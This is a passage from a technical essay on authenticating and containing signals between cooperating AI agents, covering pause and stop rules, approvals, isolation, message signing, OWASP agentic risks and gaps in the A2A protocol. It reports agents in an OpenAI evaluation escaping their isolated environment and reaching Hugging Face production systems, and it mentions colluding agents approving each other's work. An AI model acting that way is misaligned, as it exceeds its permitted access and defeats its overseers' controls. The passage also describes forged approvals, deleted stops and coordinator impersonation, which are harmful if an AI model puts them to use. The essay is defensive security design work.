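A possible compromise is to let anyone pause work briefly, but let only a verified principal extend the pause, resume work or delete anything. On ticket 17, any account could block the deployment for 15 minutes, and the platform would alert M immediately. At $100 an hour, a single false stop would cost $25.

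The compromise needs a limit on repeated pauses, because four an hour amount to a permanent stop. M could allow each account one free pause per day. If the limit were one per ticket instead, C could use it up at 9:00, and B's genuine warning at 14:00 would have no effect. To enforce a per-account limit, the platform has to identify which account posted each stop, so even a stop that anyone can post depends on some authentication. The limit works only if C can't create more accounts, as it could on a public site.

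It is harder to decide what should happen if M hasn't answered after 15 minutes. If work can't resume without M, C can halt the ticket until M wakes up. But if everything resumes automatically, a real warning posted at night delays the disaster by only 15 minutes.

It is probably best to treat reversible and irreversible work differently. After 15 minutes, the agents may go back to editing and testing, but the stop also cancels any earlier approval, so A can't deploy until M confirms it. C can still use a stop to delay the migration and force M to approve it again. Repeated requests are a nuisance and could train M to approve without reading, but a late migration usually does much less harm than a wrong one.

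C could also delete a genuine stop. The deployment program can guard against this by requiring a signed permission to proceed that expires after five minutes unless M's approval service renews it. If C then deletes or delays messages, deployment halts. Deployment also halts if the approval service fails, which is acceptable for a planned migration but could be a bad choice for an agent repairing a service customers are using.

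The deployment program should finish the current migration step and check for a stop before starting the next, since a half-changed table may be worse than either the old or the new one. A resume message also has to name the stop it lifts. Suppose M lifts A's stop at 10:05 without having seen another one that B posted at 10:04. If M's message said only "resume", it would cancel B's stop too.

### One trusted coordinator

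A team can simplify authentication by having one coordinator receive every signal, put the signals in order and tell each agent what to do. With 30 agents, the team then has only 30 connections to protect, and no agent has to decide whether to believe another.

The coordinator and the agents still have to verify each other's identity. In a fictional training scenario from the security company Snyk, an attacker starts an agent that copies the identifiers of a fleet's coordinator. The registry where agents look one another up doesn't require proof of identity, so neighbouring machines accept the copy and send it their status updates and requests. The scenario illustrates how giving one participant a central role makes it a much more rewarding target for impersonation.

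If the coordinator is a language model, C may be able to turn it into a confused deputy with authority over every agent. An ordinary program that accepts only approvals authenticated with M's own key is safer, but it is only a place to enforce the table.

### Isolation

Isolation is often cheaper than authentication. If the agents work in containers without internet access and test the migration on a copy of the database, a forged approval can ruin only the copy. If a new copy costs $20, the expected loss per approval falls from $40 to less than two cents, well below the $2 that authentication costs. Unlike signatures, isolation also limits the harm from honest mistakes and misled agents.

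In May 2026, security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advised organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and limit how far damage can spread, according to *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026). Hossain and colleagues also centre their list of open problems on containment.

Eventually, though, someone will want to apply the migration to the live database. A signal must then cross the isolation boundary, and a forged one can do its full damage. Isolation reduces the number of signals that need authentication, perhaps to one or two, but those become the ones most worth forging.

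Isolation can also fail. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment. They gained internet access and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for anything that would help them finish the task. AGNTCY, which develops identity software for agents, concludes that permissions should belong to a task rather than to an agent.

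### Signing everything

Sorting signals into nine rows takes effort, and a team may sort them wrongly. Signing every signal avoids both problems. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft published through the IETF, the main internet standards body, has agents sign every request they make.

The rule partly supports this. Once a signing program is running, one more signature costs almost nothing. If c for a progress note falls from five cents to a tenth of a cent, the expected loss of one cent justifies signing it. Signed notes also help M trace a false rumour to the agent that started it.

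Refusing unsigned signals is a separate decision, and it has most of the drawbacks. A customer who reports a bug has no key, and neither does a colleague who notices from a phone that the backup has failed. Agents that ignore every unsigned line would miss both reports. The draft is also meant to be adopted gradually, so signed and unsigned requests will coexist for some time.

The harness should therefore sign everything the agents write, but readers should demand a signature only where one is marked as required in the table. Even if everything is signed, most of the table's other columns still need to be filled in.

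### What OWASP and the A2A specification recommend

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published by a non-profit that produces security guidance, lists the ten main risks for AI agents. They include insecure communication between agents, where forged messages can misdirect a whole group; false signals that spread through automated systems; and persuasive explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. Authentication can't prevent the last of these, so M needs to see the migration itself and not only an agent's summary of it.

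PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07*, a vendor's page on the communication risk, calls for mutual authentication, signed messages, one-time values to prevent replay, a pinned protocol version, and registries that admit only verified agents. These defences cover the origin and freshness columns and part of the membership row. None of them prevents two agents from claiming the same ticket or specifies who may approve a migration.

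OWASP increasingly treats permissions as a separate problem. Its 2026 list of risks for language models moved "excessive agency", where a model can do more than it should, from sixth place to third (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*). Limiting what an agent can do lowers L for every signal it reads.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) points out further gaps, including agents that gain too much power through delegation and agents that secretly coordinate. Two colluding agents could approve each other's work with valid signatures, so where the table requires several approvers, they should be people or agents with different operators, models and sources of information.

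The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard way for agents, often from different organisations, to send one another tasks. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is stricter than the table in some respects and leaves more open in others.

| Need | What A2A provides | What a team has to add for ticket 17 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Origin | The receiving server must authenticate every request. | Proof of origin that survives when an agent passes a message on |
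| Freshness | Notifications may arrive more than once, and recipients should handle repeats safely. | A record of which approvals somebody has used |
| Authority | The server must check access for every operation, by rules of its own choosing. | A list of who may order or approve what |
| Approval | An agent can pause a task and ask for authorisation. | The migration's hash, an expiry time and a limit of one use |
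| Stop | The server must check that the sender may cancel the task, and should watch for excessive cancellations. | A short pause that any team member can cause |
| Membership | Agents may sign the "card" that describes them, and clients should check it. | A rule that refuses unsigned cards, and a list of trusted signers |

A2A authenticates every request, even one that contains only a progress note. This fits the rule, because a message from another company's agent is riskier than one from a teammate, and every web request can carry a credential with little overhead. Its stricter treatment of stops also makes sense between organisations, because cancelling ends a task, while the unauthenticated pause on ticket 17 only delays one.

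The specification ties identity to the connection rather than the message. If B forwards "M approved this" to A, A's server verifies B's identity but not M's approval.

Signing a card is optional, even though clients use the card to find out where to send their work. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide published by the foundation that hosts the protocol, describes an unverified card as "a URL a stranger chose for you". Ghumare also stresses that a valid signature shows only that nobody altered the card. The client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

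The approval row has the largest gap. When an agent needs permission for a destructive action, it can pause its task by setting it to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. If the agent that assigned the task can't give permission, it can pause its own task the same way, and so on until the request reaches a person. The first agent should then receive the permission over a separate secure channel, because every agent in the chain could read a credential sent back through the messages.

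As AGNTCY explains, A2A deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. An agent must not assume that permission for one step applies to later messages in the same task. A2A messages also have no field for the requested operation. The receiving agent therefore has to infer the operation from ordinary text, and a program between the two agents has no explicit operation to compare with M's approval.

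AGNTCY suggests adding such a field. The sender would declare a purpose, such as restarting one particular service, and the receiver would refuse anything beyond that. The declaration could only narrow what the sender may already do, since otherwise C could give itself new rights by declaring them. AGNTCY also sketches a credential tied to one task, one action and one resource, but its software doesn't issue such credentials yet. Until a standard version exists, a team that uses A2A to deploy ticket 17 has to build the permit and the program that checks it.
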